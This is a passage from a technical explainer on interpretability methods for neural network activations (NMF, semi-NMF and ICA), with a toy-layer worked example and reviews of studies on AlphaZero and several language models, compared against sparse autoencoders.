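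These results are hard to reconcile with a general preference for components over neurons, though the two studies measured different things. Dey and colleagues compared the leading components with the leading neurons, whereas the trained mask in MIB can select any coordinates that matter, regardless of variance. Distributed alignment search outperforms single coordinates on average in every row of the table, so better directions exist in Llama, but PCA doesn't reliably find them.

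Methods that are not limited to one fixed set of directions may do better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries using nonlinear functions made substantial gains on this part of MIB. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a mixture of factor analysers, with separate factors for different regions of the activation space, and reports higher scores than PCA on the colour questions in Gemma.

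## Non-negative factors and what they showed in AlphaZero

Factor analysis can leave the rotation undetermined because its loadings and scores can be positive or negative. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows only zero and positive numbers, which rules out most rotations. For example, the toy layer's difference component has a weight of −0.71 on neuron 2, so NMF cannot return it. NMF suits layers that replace negative values with zero, as AlphaZero's do. McGrath and colleagues used it on AlphaZero to look for patterns they had not defined in advance.

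### The objective and the updates

Let X be the activation matrix, without centring. NMF approximates it as

X ≈ SF

S has a row of k scores for each observation. F has k rows, each a direction with one weight per neuron. The researcher chooses k, and the algorithm looks for the non-negative S and F that minimise the sum of squared differences between X and SF.

PCA gets its components directly from the eigenvectors, but NMF has to search. If F is fixed, every local minimum of the error over S is a global one, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, points out that this no longer holds when both matrices can change, so the result may depend on the starting values. The usual algorithms alternate between the two matrices. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a particularly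 simple one:

S ← S × (XF′) / (SFF′)

F ← F × (S′X) / (S′SF)

The multiplication by S or F and the division work entry by entry. XF′ measures how well each observation matches each direction, and SFF′ measures the same for the current approximation. If the real activations match a direction better than the approximation does, the ratio is above 1 and the score goes up. Multiplying a positive number by a non-negative ratio can't make it negative, so S and F stay non-negative without a separate step to enforce the constraint. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises.

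Suppose the toy layer's directions are fixed at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the observation (2, 1) starts with a score of 1 on each. The approximation is then (3, 3). Its match with the first direction is 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 9, while the observation's match is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, so the update multiplies the first score by 5/9, giving 0.56. The second score becomes 4/9, or 0.44. Two more updates give 0.66 and 0.36. The algorithm approaches the correct scores, 1 and 0, slowly, and after 100 updates the second score is still about 0.02. A score that starts at zero stays there, so the starting scores must be positive.

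### Why the factors often look like parts

PCA reconstructs the observation (2, 1) by starting from (1.5, 1.5), then adding 0.5 to neuron 1 and subtracting 0.5 from neuron 2. NMF can't subtract, so if a direction raises a neuron that is inactive in some observation, no other direction can lower it again. The reconstruction of that observation must then either leave the direction out or contain an error. Directions used for many observations therefore tend to include only neurons that are active in all of them.

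NMF tends to find parts, but isn't guaranteed to. In the famous example, Lee and Seung applied it to face photographs and obtained separate factors for eyes, noses and mouths. Hoyer later reproduced this result, but when he ran NMF on a second collection of faces, the factors covered whole faces. Other researchers had attributed this mainly to less careful alignment of the photographs. On small patches of natural images, NMF produced round blobs instead of the oriented edges that image processing and the early visual system rely on.

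The activations of a layer that ends in a ReLU (the function that replaces negative values with zero) are already non-negative. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) made this argument for image networks before the AlphaZero study. However, non-negative activations don't imply that the features behind them only add. A neuron might compute 2A − B before the ReLU, so that feature B lowers an activation that A has raised. No non-negative direction can express this lowering effect. The next layer can also have negative weights and use the difference between two neurons, even when both activations are non-negative.

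### Many exact fits for the toy layer

In the toy layer the features only add, and NMF with two factors can reproduce every observation without error, but it can do so in more than one way.

| Features present | Activations | Scores on (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Scores on (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| A only | (2, 1) | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| B only | (1, 2) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
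| both | (3, 3) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 |

The first pair of directions recovers A and B. The second pair is the two neurons themselves, so its scores are the original activations. Both pairs have zero error, so running the algorithm from many starting points and keeping the best fit would not help choose between them.

Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, describe the problem geometrically. Non-negative combinations of a set of directions fill a cone, which in NMF must contain all the data and stay within the region where every neuron is non-negative. In the toy layer, the data lie between (2, 1) and (1, 2), so any direction from neuron 1's axis to (2, 1) can pair with any direction from (1, 2) to neuron 2's axis. Each of these ranges is 27 degrees wide. This leaves less freedom than factor analysis does, but still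 infinitely many solutions. Donoho and Stodden showed that the cone is unique under certain conditions, which roughly require some of the data to be spread across the outer faces of the non-negative region. The toy layer doesn't meet these conditions because neither neuron is ever active without the other.

The zeros in F affect whether the factorization is unique. If direction 1 uses every neuron that direction 2 uses, the researcher can subtract a little of direction 2 from direction 1 and raise the scores on direction 2 to compensate. The fit is unchanged and nothing becomes negative. For example, subtracting half of (1, 2) from (2, 1) gives (1.5, 0), which points along neuron 1. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) reviews a necessary condition for uniqueness that depends on such patterns of zeros. A layer whose features share many neurons will often fail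 this condition.

Barez and colleagues write that NMF's result is unique if each feature appears in at least one sufficiently "pure" example. This needs a qualification, because the toy layer has pure examples of both features and the neuron axes still fit exactly. Pure examples do let the researcher also require each direction to coincide with some observation, which leaves only (2, 1) and (1, 2). The assumption comes from hyperspectral imaging, where researchers work out which materials contributed to each pixel's light. They call it the pure-pixel assumption, as *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) recounts. The minimum-volume method in that paper's title looks for the tightest set of directions that still accounts for the data, which in the toy layer is again the true pair.

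Weaker conditions also guarantee a unique factorisation, but both S and F must meet them. According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the scores usually do because most of them are zero, but the directions often do not. Even a unique factorisation leaves the order and scale of the factors undetermined, since doubling a direction and halving its scores gives the same product.

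### A penalty on the scores

A different way of choosing among the fits is to prefer small scores. Hoyer, in *Non-negative sparse coding*, minimises

½‖X − SF‖² + λ × (sum of all scores)

with every direction scaled to length 1. The first term is half the squared error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fixing the lengths is necessary, because otherwise the algorithm could make the directions longer and the scores smaller until the penalty vanished.

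When the directions are scaled to length 1, the true pair gives one score of 2.24 when one feature is present and two scores of 2.24 when both are. The average total over the dataset is 0.45. With the neuron axes, the total is 3 for one feature and 6 for both, and the average is 0.60. The penalty is lower for the true pair than for any other exact fit. The total score is the length of a path from zero to the observation that runs only along the chosen directions. A straight line is the shortest path, so the total is smallest when one of the directions points directly at the observation.

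With λ = 0.1, the penalty moves the best directions in the toy layer only about a tenth of a degree from the true ones, but it makes the scores for single features 0.1 too low. More seriously, the method relies on the features sometimes occurring alone. If B appeared only when A was also present, the best two directions would be A's and the direction of both together, (3, 3), and B would have no factor of its own.

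Hoyer's own test used images of 3 × 3 pixels built from ten features: the six horizontal and vertical bars, and the four double bars formed by two neighbouring ones. With ten factors, the penalised method recovered all ten features. Plain NMF found the single bars with six factors, but with ten it didn't even get all of those right. Two single bars add up to a double bar, so six factors already reproduce every image perfectly, and adding more can't reduce the squared error. It is debatable whether a double bar should count as a feature. Hoyer could settle the question because he had made the data, but nobody can do that for a trained network.

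The penalty also has to apply to the right matrix. In his other paper, Hoyer leaves this choice to the experimenter and gives the example of a doctor studying patterns of disease. Most diseases are rare but each can cause many symptoms, so the doctor should look for sparse scores without requiring sparse directions. Likewise, each feature in the toy layer is rare but affects both neurons, so a penalty that favoured directions with few neurons would wrongly pick out the neuron axes.

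### AlphaZero's 720 factors

McGrath and colleagues used plain NMF, with no penalty on either matrix. Each row was a single square and each column a channel, the arrangement that *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* had used for image networks. They fitted 36 factors for each of the 20 blocks, 720 in all. Each factor is a direction with 256 non-negative weights that apply to every square of every position. Each square then needs 36 scores instead of 256 activations, about a seventh as many.

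Once the factors are fixed, computing the scores for a new position is the easy half of the problem because it has no bad local minima. To see what a factor responds to, McGrath and colleagues drew its 64 scores for a position as an 8 × 8 grid over the board and its pieces, with darker squares for higher scores. They did this for 50 randomly selected positions and put the complete set online. Interpreting the drawings requires assuming that an activation at a given place in the grid concerns the corresponding square and the pieces around it. The architecture encourages this alignment but doesn't enforce it.

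NMF gives the same result if the rows are shuffled, so it has no information about which squares are neighbours or even which belong to the same position. If a factor's scores form a diagonal on the board, the pattern must therefore come from the activations.

Several factors formed diagonals. One group shows the squares that the player to move can reach diagonally, and another shows the same for the opponent. In the first block, these factors cover only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. The three-square limit fits the architecture, because each convolution passes information one square further, and the initial convolution plus the two in the first block make three. AlphaZero evidently works out long moves over several blocks, which McGrath and colleagues see as part of why probes for threats improve gradually over the early blocks.

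A more complex factor appears in block 3. Its score on a square rises with the number of opposing pieces that can move there, which would help in calculating exchanges. By this point the input has passed through seven convolutions, enough to carry information from one edge of the board to the other. The factor suggests that the network accounts for the opponent's replies early, before any tree search.

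One factor may take part in choosing moves. It seems to mark squares the current player could move to, with darker shading for better moves. In the example shown, the opponent has left a queen undefended on d2, and the factor marks that square. McGrath and colleagues say only that it "appears" to show this. One direct check would be to compare the factor's scores over many positions with the probabilities the network gives to moves to each square.

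McGrath and colleagues presented all of this as preliminary. They published only a selection of the factors, and most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. They gave three possible reasons: they may have used the wrong number of factors, the alignment between grid and board may break down, or a factor may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier blocks. Their interpretations of the selected factors held in most of the random positions, but they would call an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, preferably one that changes the input and measures the effect.

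The toy layer suggests another reason a factor could be unreadable. Without a penalty, the algorithm may return a mixture of two features even when the separate features would fit equally well. A map might therefore be obscure because of which factorisation the algorithm happened to return, and not because of anything complicated in AlphaZero. This is less of a concern for the diagonal factors, since an arbitrary mixture would be unlikely to match how a bishop moves.

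### NMF since AlphaZero

The AlphaZero factorisation is now mostly of historical interest, as researchers have moved on to other networks and changed the method. In *Tackling Interpretability in Audio Classification Networks with Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2023) applied NMF to networks that classify sounds. They used it to learn a dictionary of sound patterns, then trained an interpreter to predict, from the network's hidden layers, how strongly each pattern should be present over time. The factors describe sounds rather than the activations themselves, so a listener can play back the parts of a recording that mattered most to the decision.

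Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, list other uses in image classifiers and image generators, where NMF isolates parts such as eyes and noses. NMF is harder to apply to language models because many of their activations are negative. Classical NMF would require transforming the activations first, and Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure the researcher wants to study. They add that fitting large numbers of factors is computationally demanding. Most work on factoring language model activations has therefore used *semi-NMF*, which keeps the scores non-negative but allows negative weights in the directions.

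The scores still cannot be negative, so an observation contains either some amount of a factor or none. But one factor can now cancel another's effect on a neuron, and *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) notes that this extra flexibility can make the result harder to interpret. It also lets more sets of factors fit the activations exactly, so some further restriction is needed to choose among them. In the toy layer, for example, semi-NMF could return (3, −1) and (−1, 3), a pair that NMF excludes.

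### Semi-NMF in language models

Shafran and colleagues factored activations from the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinearity to get the neuron activations, and multiplies these by a second matrix to produce its output. Each factor is a combination of neurons, so multiplying it by the second matrix shows what it contributes to the rest of the model.

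They restricted each direction to its largest 1 per cent of weights by absolute value (5 per cent in GPT-2) and set the others to zero. This makes the directions sparse, which would fail in the toy layer. It assumes that each feature uses a small group of neurons, which is more plausible in Llama, where 1 per cent still leaves about 140 neurons, than in a layer with two neurons.

Shafran and colleagues learned between 100 and 400 factors from only 200 sentences, written by another language model to illustrate 20 concepts. To test detection, they had a language model describe each factor from its highest-scoring passages, then write five new sentences that fit the description and five that didn't. More than three quarters of the factors matched the first five sentences more closely than the other five. On this test, semi-NMF did about as well as or better than large public sparse autoencoders,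 and better than small ones they trained on the same 200 sentences.

They tested steering by amplifying one factor while the model continued the words "I think that". They tried the factor and its negative at seven strengths each, and sampled eight continuations for each combination. A language model rated how well the continuations expressed the concept and how fluent they were, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination. Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer they tested. It often matched or beat the difference in averages, a simple supervised method that did better than PCA in AxBench. The table shows semi-NMF's scores in Llama for three levels of sparsity.

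| Weights kept | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

These scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2, and they vary a great deal between factors, with standard deviations of up to 0.32 for the 1 per cent setting. Semi-NMF steers best, but no method steers very well. Sparse directions do better in every column, which gives some support to the idea of small neuron groups. Shafran and colleagues call 1 per cent the best setting for detection too, but keeping 10 per cent gave slightly higher detection scores in four of the six layers.

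The comparison with sparse autoencoders also favors semi-NMF in some ways. The test drew 100 features at random from the public autoencoders, which were trained on general text, whereas semi-NMF's factors came from sentences written to express clear concepts. The small autoencoders were trained on the same sentences as semi-NMF, but autoencoders need a lot of training data. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of them and report that some settings made too many features active at once, while others left many features permanently unused. Semi-NMF looks like a good choice for a small, focused dataset. Barez and colleagues note that systematic comparisons at a larger scale are still limited, and Shafran and colleagues leave extending the method to thousands of factors for future work.

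Non-uniqueness also remains a concern, because two different sets of factors can score equally well on average, just as two pairs of directions fit the toy layer equally well. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the starting values and take the similar average scores for detection and steering as a sign of robustness. Matching the factors from one run to those from another would be a better test of robustness.

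### What the neuron groups had in common

Shafran and colleagues fitted semi-NMF to 200 sentences about units of time and found factors for each day of the week. These factors share a core group of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. The factors for Saturday and Sunday overlap more with each other than with those for the weekdays.

They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the model's logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Amplifying the core group raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 (Tuesday) and 4.5 (Thursday). It also lowered the logits of the other days, except that Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday's logit and Saturday's slightly raised Sunday's. This is much stronger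 evidence than the overlap alone, because general disruption of the model would be unlikely to raise the right day's logit and lower nearly all the rest.

This example also shows concretely what a polysemantic neuron is. A neuron in the core group is part of seven factors, and looking at it alone would show only that it relates to days. The factor for Monday combines it with neurons that distinguish Monday from the other days.

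Shafran and colleagues looked for the same structure more widely by applying semi-NMF a second time, to the factors, which groups specific "child" factors under broader "parents". They used 873 sentences about everyday objects and their parts, such as a car and its tyres, and measured what share of the tokens that the children promoted most strongly were also among the parent's top 50. The average was 46 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma. When randomly chosen factors replaced the parents, it was 5 per cent in Llama and 0 per cent in Gemma.

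They conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the decomposition, but the comparison with random factors is too weak to establish this. The second factorisation approximates each child as a sum of parents, so a parent will usually resemble its children and promote some of the same tokens. Random factors have no such resemblance. A fairer comparison would run both steps on activations with the hierarchy scrambled, to measure how much overlap the method produces by itself.

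## Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a way to choose among the possible factorings of a layer by assuming that the underlying sources vary independently. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces it with the cocktail-party problem. Two people talk at once, two microphones each record a different mixture of the voices, and the task is to recover the voices from the recordings alone. In the toy layer, A and B correspond to the voices and the two neurons correspond to the microphones.

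ICA uses the factor model without the noise, x = Ms, where s holds the sources and M is an unknown mixing matrix. It determines the rotation from information that the covariance matrix does not contain.

Independence is a stronger requirement than zero correlation. The scores on the toy layer's two principal components are uncorrelated but not independent. Whenever the difference score is not zero, exactly one feature is present, so the sum score must be 1.70.

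### Centring, whitening and rotating

The method has three steps.

1. Centre the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means transforming them so that every direction has a variance of 1 and the scores are uncorrelated. One way is to compute the principal component scores and divide each by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the toy layer, this divides the sum score by 0.9 and the difference score by 0.3.
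3. Rotate the whitened scores until they are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

| Features present | Whitened sum | Whitened difference | First rotated score | Second rotated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −0.47 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| A only | 1.89 | 2.36 | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| B only | 1.89 | −2.36 | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| both | 4.24 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The directions of A and B were 37 degrees apart in the original activations. After whitening, A moves the scores by (2.36, 2.36) and B moves them by (2.36, −2.36), which are at right angles. Whitening makes the directions of any set of independent sources perpendicular, so ICA only has to find the remaining rotation, which is 45 degrees here. After this rotation, the first score depends only on A and the second only on B, so ICA has recovered both features.

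ICA looks for non-Gaussian scores because of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so a mixture of A and B looks more Gaussian than either feature alone. ICA works with at most one Gaussian source. If all the sources were Gaussian, it would fail because the whitened data would form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle.

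### Excess kurtosis

The classical measure of non-Gaussianity is *excess kurtosis*. For a score y with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

A standardized Gaussian has an average fourth power of 3, so its excess kurtosis is zero. Excess kurtosis is positive for a score that usually stays near its mean but occasionally goes far from it, and negative for a flat distribution such as the uniform one.

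Feature A, after centring and scaling, equals 3 with probability 0.1 and −0.33 with probability 0.9. Its average fourth power is 8.11, so its excess kurtosis is about 5.1, as is B's. The kurtosis of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its kurtosis by the fourth power of that constant. An equal mixture of A and B with variance 1 gives each a weight of 0.71. Since 0.71⁴ is 0.25, the mixture's excess kurtosis is 0.25 × 5.1 + 0.25 × 5.1, or about 2.6.

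Both principal components of the toy layer are equal mixtures of this kind, because the minus sign in the difference component disappears when raised to the fourth power. This means PCA happened to return the most Gaussian rotation.

PCA tends to overlook rare features, whereas kurtosis favours them. A binary feature that is on with probability p has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 95 for a feature present in 1 per cent of observations, zero at about 21 per cent and −2 at 50 per cent. Hyvärinen and Oja consider non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis very rare, but a network could easily have features that are on about a fifth of the time, and kurtosis would not distinguish those from Gaussian noise.

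Outliers are a more serious problem. The stray observation from the first section, in which neuron 1 outputs 1,000, would give that neuron an excess kurtosis of nearly 1,000. An algorithm that maximised kurtosis would return the stray row as its first component.

### Finding the rotation

The usual algorithm is FastICA. In its simplest form, it starts with a random direction w of length 1 in the whitened data and repeats the update

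w ← E[z(w·z)³] − 3w

where z is the whitened activation vector. After each update it scales w back to length 1. In the toy layer, the update cubes w's weights on A and B, apart from a common factor. A direction 30 degrees from A has weights of 0.87 and 0.50. Their cubes are 0.65 and 0.125, which puts the new direction 11 degrees from A, and the next update brings it within half a degree. To find several components, the algorithm keeps their directions at right angles to each other.

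Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that many other functions can replace kurtosis, including some that resist outliers. A common choice is the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, which grows almost in proportion to the score when the score is large. Raising the score from 3 to 30 multiplies its fourth power by 10,000 but this function by only about 13.

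### What ICA leaves undetermined

ICA cannot determine a source's sign, because flipping the sign of both the source and its column in M leaves the activations unchanged. It cannot determine the scale for the same reason, so the convention is to give every source a variance of 1. The order of the components is also arbitrary, whereas PCA can rank its components by variance.

ICA gives each component two directions, one for reading its score from the activations and one for writing it back. For A, the reading direction is proportional to (2, −1), which matches the weights of the probe for A in the first section, although ICA used no labels. The writing direction is (2, 1). A's reading direction is at right angles to B's direction, (1, 2), so B has no effect on A's score.

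Standard ICA finds at most as many components as there are neurons. If the toy layer also represented a third feature, its two components could not match all three. The independence assumption is also restrictive because ICA makes its scores uncorrelated. If two features tend to occur together, as words about banks and words about money do, no pair of components can match both exactly.

### A test on artificial filters

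In 2020, Dey and colleagues compared ICA with three other methods on a layer they built from 28 Gabor filters, which respond to striped patterns and resemble filters in the early visual system and in trained image networks. They varied the spacing of the stripes (frequency), their angle, and the position of light and dark within each filter (phase). A good method should find a separate direction for each of these properties.

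They fitted each method to the filters' activations and generated a sequence of 32 images along every component, much as in the later AlexNet study. They then looked for a property that changed across the sequence. They tried three components and then six, and the outcome was the same.

| Property | PCA | ICA | NMF | Locally linear embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | found | found | missed | missed |
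| Angle | missed | found | missed | missed |
| Phase | found | found | missed | missed |

Dey and colleagues suspected that PCA missed angle because its components must be orthogonal, and the way their software performs ICA supports this. It runs ICA on the leading principal components, so with three components, both methods work in the same three-dimensional space. Any information about angle that ICA recovered was therefore also present in the three principal components, but along different axes.

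They also applied both methods to the first two layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, using 16 components. Earlier studies of its neurons had led them to expect seven properties, three for stripes and four for colour contrasts. ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the green–red contrast in both layers and frequency in the first.

In both experiments, the researchers judged the images themselves, knowing what they were looking for. They acknowledged the risk of confirmation bias and published the images so that others could check their judgments. The artificial filters also don't follow ICA's model, because a filter's response is not a sum of a frequency part, an angle part and a phase part. ICA did well here, but its guarantee of recovering the true sources doesn't apply.

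### The disputed baseline in language models

For some time, ICA's reputation for language models rested on one comparison. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared their autoencoders with ICA, PCA, single coordinates and random directions in the small model Pythia-70M. GPT-4 described each direction from passages on which that direction scored highly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the direction's scores on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual scores measured how interpretable the direction was.

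The autoencoders did far better than the alternatives in the early layers. ICA, the best of the alternatives, roughly matched the autoencoders in layer 4, and in the final layer the autoencoders had hardly any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues attribute ICA's performance to its search for non-Gaussian directions, since directions with higher kurtosis tended to get higher interpretability scores. The correlation was weak, though, at 0.24 in the paper's text and 0.15 in the accompanying table.

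Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens*, a June preprint, that comparisons like this underestimated ICA because they implemented it poorly. They point out that the earlier baseline ran a standard FastICA routine on a CPU, with no adjustments for language models. Cunningham and colleagues had found the routine slow to converge, so they fitted ICA on only about 4 million activations, fewer than they used for the autoencoders and PCA.

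A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because Liu and Han used only 1 million activations per layer. Failure to converge is more plausible, and their experiments show how often it happens without adjustments. But they did not repeat the original comparison on Pythia with the same scoring method, so it is unknown how much a better fit would have changed the result. That result was also not especially bad for ICA.

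### Getting ICA to converge

Liu and Han fitted ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, taken at random positions in a general collection of text. The residual stream is the vector that each transformer block reads and adds to. They also fitted ICA to the embedding layer, which contains one fixed vector for every token.

Before centring, they divided each activation vector by its length. This *row normalisation* stops massive activations from dominating the fit, but it also discards the vectors' lengths. In the toy layer, A's activation becomes (0.89, 0.45) and B's becomes (0.45, 0.89), but the activation for both together becomes (0.71, 0.71), about half their sum. The normalised layer is therefore no longer an exact mixture of A and B.

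FastICA normally counts a fit as successful only when every component has almost stopped moving between updates. In a layer with hundreds of components, one that keeps oscillating can make the whole fit fail. Liu and Han therefore added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if the 95th percentile of these movements is below the threshold. They keep the remaining components but mark them as unstable. The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed.

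| Activations used | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the two changes together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut the total number of updates by about a fifth. Some of that gain comes from defining success more leniently. Under the strict rule, normalisation alone raises the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8 with a million activations, but doesn't change it with 100,000.

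Convergence also doesn't show that the components are right. Nine layers passed with only 1,000 activations, which is more than passed under the strict rule with a million. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 coordinates, and with so few activations per coordinate, ICA can easily find directions along which one or two activations are extreme by chance.

If a layer fails even the fallback rule, Liu and Han halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Some layers therefore end up with far fewer components than coordinates.

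### What the components respond to

Liu and Han sampled 50 stable components from each model to find out whether people could interpret them. They describe the labelling as their own manual work, done by "expert annotators" with software built for the project. For each component, an annotator studied the highest-scoring passages, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component. The two signs of a component can respond to different things, so the annotators labelled only the sign with the strongest example.

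| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

142 of the 150 components received a label. More than a third respond mainly to particular words. For example, one GPT-2 component scores −22.7 on "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, but 1.5 when "through" replaces it. Others respond to more abstract patterns, such as advice about video games (in GPT-2) or references back to one of two alternatives that the text has just introduced (in Gemma).

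A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of sentences, and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The expert saw the original labels first, so the check shows that the labels make decent predictions, but not that two people would independently arrive at the same label. The check also had no comparison group, such as labels produced with the same effort for random directions or autoencoder features, so it doesn't show how much of the success is due to ICA.

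The complete list of labels gives some further evidence that non-Gaussianity matters. Six of the eight unclear components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, but only one of the 127 high-confidence components does. A researcher with limited time could reasonably examine the components with the lowest kurtosis last.

However, high kurtosis may favour simple features. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs. They ran the model on only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to eleven, until the component was again among the 15 strongest with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis generally needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Components that needed the most text were often most common in the middle layers.

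They also followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. In the embedding layer, all four occurrences have the same components. In later layers of GPT-2, the first riverside use activates components for water, place and sitting. The second still activates components for finance, because the words that identify it as a riverbank come afterwards and the model has not yet processed them.

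### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han tested the components on two tasks from SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. The first, sparse probing, selects the few features that best separate one class of text from the others and trains a linear probe on those alone. Over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with large public autoencoders and consistently better than PCA and ITDA, a less compute-intensive way to build a dictionary of directions. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also beat smaller autoencoders, so its results there aren't due merely to having fewer features to choose from.

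In the second task, the researchers set the features most associated with a class to zero and measure whether this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. ICA did better than the autoencoders when they removed a small or medium number of features, but the autoencoders matched it and sometimes did better when they removed more. According to the project page for *ICA Lens*, removing 500 features, for example, takes out a large share of ICA's small set, so the damage spreads to other classes. Liu and Han warn against relying on this task alone, because its results can depend heavily on the settings.

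ICA's main advantage over autoencoders is that it takes less computing power. According to Liu and Han, training Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. ICA needs no such training, so refitting it for a new layer or dataset is practical. Liu has since published fits for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. But ICA can't provide as many features as an autoencoder, and Liu and Han recommend it as a first look at a model rather than a replacement for autoencoders.

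The two methods find partly the same directions. For each component, Liu and Han found the autoencoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The median for the labelled components was about 0.43 in all three models. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions.

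The closest matches reached 0.68 to 0.75, and in the examples Liu and Han checked, those autoencoder features were active on the same token as the component. A public website labeled one matched feature as positive affirmations and encouragement, but that label is questionable because the matching component responded to narratives about women. The feature's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms and fell to 77.0 when the woman was changed to a man.

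At the other extreme, some components had similarities of 0.10 or less with every autoencoder direction. One of these, in GPT-2's first layer, responds to the word "water". Its nearest autoencoder feature was inactive on the example where the component was most active.

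## Finding more features than there are neurons

For a layer of n neurons, PCA and ICA each return at most n directions. PCA's directions are orthogonal eigenvectors of an n-by-n covariance matrix, and ICA's are orthogonal in the whitened data, which has at most n dimensions. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so both methods would have to miss or merge some of them. NMF can be run with more factors than neurons, but Hoyer's bars example showed that plain NMF may use the extra factors badly once a smaller number fits the data exactly.

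### A third feature in the toy layer

Suppose the toy layer also represents a feature D, which raises both neurons equally. D is either absent (0) or present at strength 3.

neuron 1 = 2A + B + D
neuron 2 = A + 2B + D

D alone produces the activation (3, 3), the same as A and B together. Other combinations also produce (3, 3), such as D at strength 1.5 with half of A and half of B, because raising A and B by equal amounts and lowering D by three times as much leaves both neurons unchanged.

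ICA and linear probes compute a feature as a weighted sum of the neurons, and no weighted sum can isolate D. The weights must be in the proportion 1 to −2 to cancel A and 2 to −1 to cancel B. Both conditions hold only if the weights are zero, which cancels D as well.

The usual choice is the sparsest reading, which explains each activation with the fewest active features. Here that is D alone, because A with B needs two features. Hoyer's penalty on the total score also favors D, but by a narrower margin. With every direction scaled to length 1, D needs a score of 4.24, while A and B need 2.24 each, or 4.47 in total.

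How often that choice is right depends on how common D is. If D is present in 1 observation in 10, independently of A and B, then D is the correct reading of (3, 3) 90 per cent of the time. If D is present in 1 observation in 1,000, the figure falls to less than 8 per cent.

A sparse method may find D even when the layer has no such feature. In the original toy layer, adding a third direction along (1, 1) lowers the average total score from 0.447 to 0.445, because observations with both features then need one score instead of two. Hoyer's double bars are an example of the same problem. Sparsity lets a method find more directions than there are neurons, but a direction found this way may stand for a combination of features.

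### Sparse autoencoders

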